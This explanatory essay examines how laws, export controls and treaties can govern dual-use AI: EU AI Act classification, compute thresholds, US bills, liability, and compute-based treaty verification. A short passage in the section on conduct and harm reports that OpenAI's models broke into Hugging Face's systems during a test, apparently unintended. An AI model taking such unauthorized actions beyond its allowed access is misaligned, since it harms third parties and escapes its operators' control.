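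Classifying an AI system by its intended purpose works badly for a chatbot that can screen applicants, write poems and repair code. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

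Suppose two companies sell the same model as an office assistant. One advertises it for any task, including sorting job applications, while the other rules out recruitment in all its materials. Under the Commission's interpretation, the first product is high-risk and the second is not, even though an employer could use either one to sort applications.

An employer who did this with the second product might become responsible for it, because anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including detailed technical documentation. The employer would need the developer's help with that, but a developer that has clearly ruled out such a change does not have to hand over its documentation. The duty would then fall on the party that knows less about the model. A regulator would also struggle to notice the change, since it happens inside the employer's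 office.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. This describes how people use chatbots, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention.

Neither reading covers much criminal use. The Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside a system's intended purpose, and no provider advertises its chatbot for crime. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* discusses a category with a similar problem, systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election". A general-purpose chatbot might influence more voters than a specialised campaign tool, even if nobody intended it to.

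An amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. One reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it doesn't make it easier to say what a chatbot is for. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly gained itself time.

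### Training compute and ability

For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act uses a threshold that has nothing to do with purpose. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate for a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

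Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Training it on 18 trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold. The developer would then have to test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

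Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the chips used. But Wang and colleagues argue that features like compute and size are poor proxies for the many harms a model might do. In their view, regulators rely on these features, and end up with broad but shallow rules, because a children's story and a legal brief raise such different concerns that the models that write them have only technical features in common.

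The larger version of Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left many viruses out of its training data, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training therefore took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold, and a model that handles only DNA may not count as general-purpose anyway. A chatbot could exceed the threshold yet contain much less information about viruses.

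The threshold also becomes less accurate with time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, it will fall to a tenth in a little over three years. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with far less training.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 tried to define dangerous ability directly. It described a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One example was helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because fine-tuning can easily remove them.

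A regulator applying this definition would have needed to know what each model could do, including after modification, and testing is bad at showing that a model lacks an ability. The order therefore also set thresholds for training compute. Until the government wrote better criteria, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Evo 2 used about 22 times the biological threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the model came out.

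The objection to using training compute as a threshold is strongest if the law treats compute as a measure of danger. The EU AI Act mostly uses it to decide which developers must assess their models for risks. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below it. This seems a reasonable use of a crude number, provided someone keeps updating it. A regulator who fully understood every model could regulate each one according to its abilities instead.

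### Company procedures

A law can avoid some of this difficulty by regulating how companies manage risk, without defining a dangerous model in detail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. California's S.B. 53 already requires this of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

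The European Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments, under which a company assigns four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that this management works. The company must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. A regulator can check these things without understanding the model's activations.

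A company might follow procedural rules by naming someone responsible for risk, running 10,000 tests and filing the results on time, and still release a model with an ability that none of the tests detected. The rules do prevent plain negligence, and they create records that officials can ask about later. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

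American federal policy relies on promises for now. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, so a company that breaks it breaks no law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January.

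Three proposals from members of Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What a developer would face |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
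| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |

None of these proposals is law, and SAFE is only a discussion draft. SAFE is also the only one with backing from both parties, though just one Republican supports it. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. It would let the government require limits on how fast a company's models gain abilities, or on the resources that go into developing them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

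The proposals have changed quickly. The Great American AI Act, a June draft, covered developers with revenue above $500 million, according to ArcaMax. Revenue is easy to check, but a nonprofit institute could publish a dangerous biological model and stay well below the limit. The draft would also override state laws on developing models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

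FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on the quality of the independent evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, praised an earlier version of FRONTIER in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Freedman argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so a competitive market of verifiers would work better than fixed rules. But competition could reward leniency if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Freedman proposes holding verifiers accountable for real outcomes, which would first require someone to measure those outcomes.

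### Conduct and harm

Criminal law mostly regulates what people do, whatever tool they use. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally break into a computer, whether the intruder uses a model or guesses a password. Even if a security tester and a thief sent a model the same request, a court can distinguish them because it can hear from the network's owner and learn what each of them did next. Dual use is therefore easier to handle with rules about conduct than with rules about models.

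The disadvantage is that a court usually acts after the damage is done, and punishment cannot undo harm such as an epidemic. Laws against attempts and conspiracies allow earlier arrests, but prosecutors still have to prove intent and find a defendant they can bring to trial. They are unlikely to manage that with hackers working for a foreign government.

Criminal law is even harder to apply when nobody intended the crime. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, apparently without anyone wanting them to. A victim would normally turn to civil liability, which covers carelessness as well as intent. They would then have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss.

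When each victim must prove that a model caused their harm, its developer can end up paying for too little of the harm or too much. In the imaginary year, attackers used a model in 12 hospital break-ins, nine of which would have happened anyway. If nobody can tell which nine, each hospital can show only a 25% chance that the model made the difference. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely than not, so all 12 claims fail and the developer pays nothing for the three break-ins its model caused. If the model had caused nine of the 12, each hospital could show a 75% chance, and the developer might have to pay for all 12, including the three that would have happened anyway.

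Understanding the model would help only with part of this. An expert might show why a safeguard failed and what the attacker learned as a result, but that wouldn't show whether the attacker would have succeeded with older tools, which depends on the attacker. Courts are also often reluctant to blame a company for a crime that someone else chose to commit, unless the company should have foreseen it.

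A revised EU product liability directive will make some claims easier. It counts software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the person has shown that they are likely.

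This responds directly to opacity, and it should help people injured by AI medical devices. It offers less to victims of misuse, since a model that writes good code for a thief may not be defective. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover its own losses. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

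The SAFE AI Act would make American developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could benefit from this rule. The rule might not cover a thief's break-in, because the thief intended it.

### Transfers to other countries

Export controls traditionally depend on measurements. For instance, governments control thermal cameras partly by their frame rate, which an official can check. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explained in 2026 how governments try to extend this system to AI.

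Export controls can cover a model, or the data and algorithms behind it, as software or as technology. The control lists include some software in its own right, and they also cover software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Controls on technology cover information "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled level of performance.

Suppose a company trains a model on labelled pictures of tanks so that a missile can recognise them. The choice of pictures and labels reveals the purpose, and the model probably meets the test. Many arms makers prepare their own data this way, which makes such cases easier to classify. A general-purpose vision model might recognise tanks nearly as well, but nobody designed it for missiles. SIPRI warns that controlling all such general-purpose models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

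Information in the public domain is also generally exempt. The exemption protects science and ordinary publishing, but it means that a company may need a licence to send its model's weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for everyone. A US rule of January 2025 would have left the same gap by controlling the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations while exempting published ones. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

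Catch-all controls cover unlisted items if they are going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo. These controls target harmful use more directly, but they depend on the exporter knowing or suspecting that use. Officials also rarely see software transfers, so they rely on audits and digital forensics to find violations.

In June 2026, the US government went further by treating use of a model on the developer's own servers as an export. This was the directive that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The rule depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic had never needed to collect.

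China's commerce ministry proposed narrower controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licences for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

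The Chinese draft would be easier to enforce than the American directive, because a company knows when it installs a model in a foreign data centre. But a foreigner who wanted help with an attack could use the website. Neither can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

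Chips are an obvious chokepoint because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones, but governments still have to find out where the chips go. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Huang had really "counted every one".

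### Why some weapons treaties are harder than others

A government can restrict exports on its own, but it will usually limit its own military only if it can check that rivals are doing the same. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difficulty of checking to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely both militaries and the civilian economy use it.

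If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely to catch treaty violations. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty. Either problem alone may be manageable, but together they can mean that any inspection thorough enough to be useful reveals more than states will accept.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
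|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range rockets after 1970: treaties with various kinds of checking | Warships: treaties that rivals checked with their own intelligence |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: no treaty |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. They found strong support for the theory in 23 cases, moderate support in one and no clear evidence either way in five.

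Anti-satellite weapons are the closest parallel to AI. Early satellites did few things, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspection rules. By the 1970s, armies, shipping companies and surveyors were coming to rely on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

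The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted it was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal information whose disclosure would "create an unacceptable risk". Poor relations alone do not explain these failures, since in June 1979 the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which they could tell apart from space rockets.

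These problems are worse with AI. A flaw-finding model can become a weapon with only a different request, while the Shuttle would have needed at least a new mission. The model's files look the same for either use, and companies, hospitals and armies all use such models. An inspector with full access to a model's weights might also be able to leave with a copy, which an inspector could not do with a satellite. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to control military AI by treaty to fail, partly because signs of how a system is used would be hidden in opaque code.

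Transparent code would reveal what a specialised system is for, such as guiding missiles, but an army and a bank can use the same general-purpose model, so its code would not show how each uses it.

The prediction is plausible but less secure than the 23 successes make it seem. Only five cases combine low distinguishability with high integration, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments may have had little reason to limit. The study also left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, so they are applying their theory to something outside the group they tested. A technology can also change categories. A missile freeze failed in the 1960s, when military and space rockets looked alike, and became possible after their designs and launch sites diverged.

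They suggest regulating behaviour instead of ability. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, which would have been much harder to check. A treaty could similarly ban attacks on hospitals' computers without mentioning AI, and no one would have to inspect a model. But governments could respond only after an attack, and would first have to work out who was behind it.

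### Checking a treaty on AI

Other researchers think that states could verify limits on AI by monitoring the computing it uses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 5,000 of them running for 90 days do about 1.6 × 10²⁵, so projects of this size can exceed the EU's threshold. States would have to check that the work they declare to each other obeys the rules and that they are not doing any other work in secret.

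An inspector could check declared work by picking pieces of a training run at random and repeating them on a computer that both sides trust. If 5% of the pieces were falsely reported, repeating 60 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The method requires a complete record, and a repeated calculation has to match the original closely enough to reveal a false report.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to get such a record. A device on a data centre's outside connection would compute a short code, called a hash, from all the traffic. The hash reveals practically nothing about the data, but would change if the data were changed. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. This reduces the risk to secrets because the inspector does not have to keep the traffic. Inspectors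 would still have to stop someone from carrying results out on a disk.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines whether the electricity grid could reveal undeclared data centres. With cooling, 5,000 chips might draw seven megawatts, about 0.014% of demand in a country that uses 50 gigawatts. Grids lose far more than that in their wires, so national totals would not reveal the site. Meters on local lines might, since seven megawatts is roughly what 6,000 American homes use. The study does not cover sites that generate their own power, which someone determined to avoid detection would probably build.

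No single verification method has to be perfect. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time. But the three technical layers need much more development, and a violator could probably evade them today. On the same assumptions, the other three alone would miss 12.5% of violations, and more if a state used a small team loyal enough not to report the project or reveal it in interviews.

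*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evasion, so the untested parts of verification matter. Inspectors can at least start with familiar methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements and lists on-site inspectors in seven, tamper-proof cameras in five and cryptographic proof of training in four. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to be continuous.

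These proposals address part of Vaynman and Volpe's argument. They classify models by something measurable, such as the compute used to train them or whether they passed a required test, rather than by whether they are military, which is hard to determine. They also try to let inspectors check these facts without seeing the model. A treaty on the size of training runs therefore looks more achievable than the theory suggests, though nobody has yet shown that it would work between rivals.

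Such a treaty would not control what states did with the models they were allowed to train. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whether a technical rule achieves its political aim is a separate question. An army could use a model that had passed every inspection to choose targets, probably on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. A treaty against that use would again need inspectors to tell military work from civilian work.

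*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two fallbacks for states that do not trust the monitoring. They could show each other everything their chips are running, which would expose commercial and military secrets, or they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. Switched-off chips are much easier to check, but they can't do any civilian work.
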